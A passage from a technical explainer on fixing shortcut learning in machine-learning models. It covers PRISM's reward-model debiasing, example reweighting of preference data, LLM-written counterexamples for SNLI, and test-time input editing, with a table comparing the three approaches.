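The first term works like a mild example weight, giving at most slightly more influence to pairs that the shortcut can't decide. When the scores differ by 1, an ordinary pair pushes them apart with a strength of 0.27. With $\lambda_1=0.1$, the highest value in the experiments, a pair with equal length and tone pushes them apart with a strength of 0.29. Most of the correction probably comes from the second term, which penalizes scores that rise or fall with a named feature.

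PRISM needs a measurement of every feature for every answer. A program counts the characters and calculates the share of distinct words, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Including helpfulness is questionable, since people presumably want a reward model to favor helpful answers. If the method treats that rating like the others, it penalizes part of what the model should learn.

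PRISM scored 87.8% on the RewardBench benchmark. An ordinary reward model with the same base model averaged 84.7% across the four categories, although Ye and colleagues print 83.6% for it in one row. On RM-Bench, which includes subtle differences in style, PRISM scored 71.0% and the next best model 70.1%. At RM-Bench's hardest level, PRISM chose the better answer only 46.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while another model reached 53.0%. The scores PRISM gave answers on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, so removing those correlations did not make it reliable on the hard cases.

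Preference data can also use plain example weights. If people chose the longer answer in 70% of the pairs, weights of 0.71 for those pairs and 1.67 for the others would make length uninformative and reduce the effective sample size to 84% of the original. But a project has to measure the direction of the shortcut in each dataset. Reward models often favor long answers, whereas *UNMASK* found that in one part of the RewardBench 2 data, answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected.

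### Writing the missing counterexamples

A project that knows the shortcut but has few counterexamples can have a language model write them. Román Jaimes started from the 20 two-word phrases most closely tied to SNLI labels. GPT-5 mini rewrote the premise of each selected pair to change the label and kept the hypothesis the same. In one case, a white dog that jumps to catch a toy became a dog that swims underwater to catch it, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment. Every model on a panel of language models had to agree before a new pair entered the dataset.

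As in FEVER Symmetric, each hypothesis now appears with two different labels. This also works for "nobody is", which no weights could balance. The training set combined 14,631 original pairs, their 14,631 rewritten versions and 29,262 random SNLI pairs. Román Jaimes drew new random pairs for each of three passes so that the model, ELECTRA-Small, would not forget the original task.

Consistency, the share of cases in which the model labels both the original and the rewritten pair correctly, rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, a gain of about 82 of the 468 test cases. Accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. However, the same language models wrote the training and test edits, so part of the gain in consistency may come from learning their style. The earlier finding that model-written NLI data contain their own shortcuts supports this concern. *UNMASK* kept its edits out of training partly for this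 reason.

### Editing the input instead of the model

Matton and colleagues apply the same knowledge after training. Their method was published in October 2026 and needs neither labeled data nor access to the model's parameters. For each new text, a second language model writes one version for every possible value of the shortcut, and the main model classifies all of them. The final prediction is a weighted average:

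$$f(x)=\sum_s w_s\,M(x_s),$$

where $x_s$ is the version with shortcut value $s$ and $M(x_s)$ is the main model's probability for the label.

Suppose a model predicts occupation from biographies, with gender as the shortcut. In the training data, 90% of the biographies for one occupation describe women, and 90% of those for the other describe men. If the job description alone gives the first occupation a probability of 0.60, a model that also uses gender gives it 0.93 when the biography is about a woman and 0.14 when the same biography is about a man. The simple average of these two predictions is 0.54. The best weights for them, 0.58 and 0.42, give exactly 0.60.

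The calculation assumes, as the product of experts does, that the shortcut and the rest of the text are independent given the label. The shortcut then adds a constant to the predicted log odds. Equal weights distort the probabilities but preserve the ranking of the texts. The best weights depend on the training data, which the user may not have. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the main model gives each edited text. They return to equal weights if any of three checks suggests that the estimate is unreliable or unnecessary.

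On two text-classification benchmarks with six language models, the method did better than other test-time corrections and often came close to fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut was balanced. It suits gender better than negation, because the editor has to change the shortcut without changing anything relevant to the label, and removing "not" usually changes the label.

### When weighting is the cheapest choice

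| | Example weights | Written counterexamples | Edits at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named shortcut | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Labeled training data | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Counterexamples in the original data | Needed | Not needed | Assumed by the theory |
| Training | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Language model for editing | Not needed | Needed once | Needed for every new text |

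Weighting adds the least work when a project is already going to train a model and can detect the shortcut with a simple program. Computing the weights then takes little more than counting, and the finished model needs no extra compute to run. A project can also estimate beforehand whether it has enough counterexamples. With two labels and a uniform target, the weighted examples that contain the shortcut have an effective sample size of at most four times the number of counterexamples. With three labels, the limit is 2.25 times if the counterexamples are evenly split between the two labels the shortcut doesn't predict.

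A word with 1,000 counterexamples in a three-label dataset could therefore keep an effective sample size of up to 2,250, so reweighting is worth trying first. "Nobody" has only 13 counterexamples, so a small budget is better spent on writing more of them.
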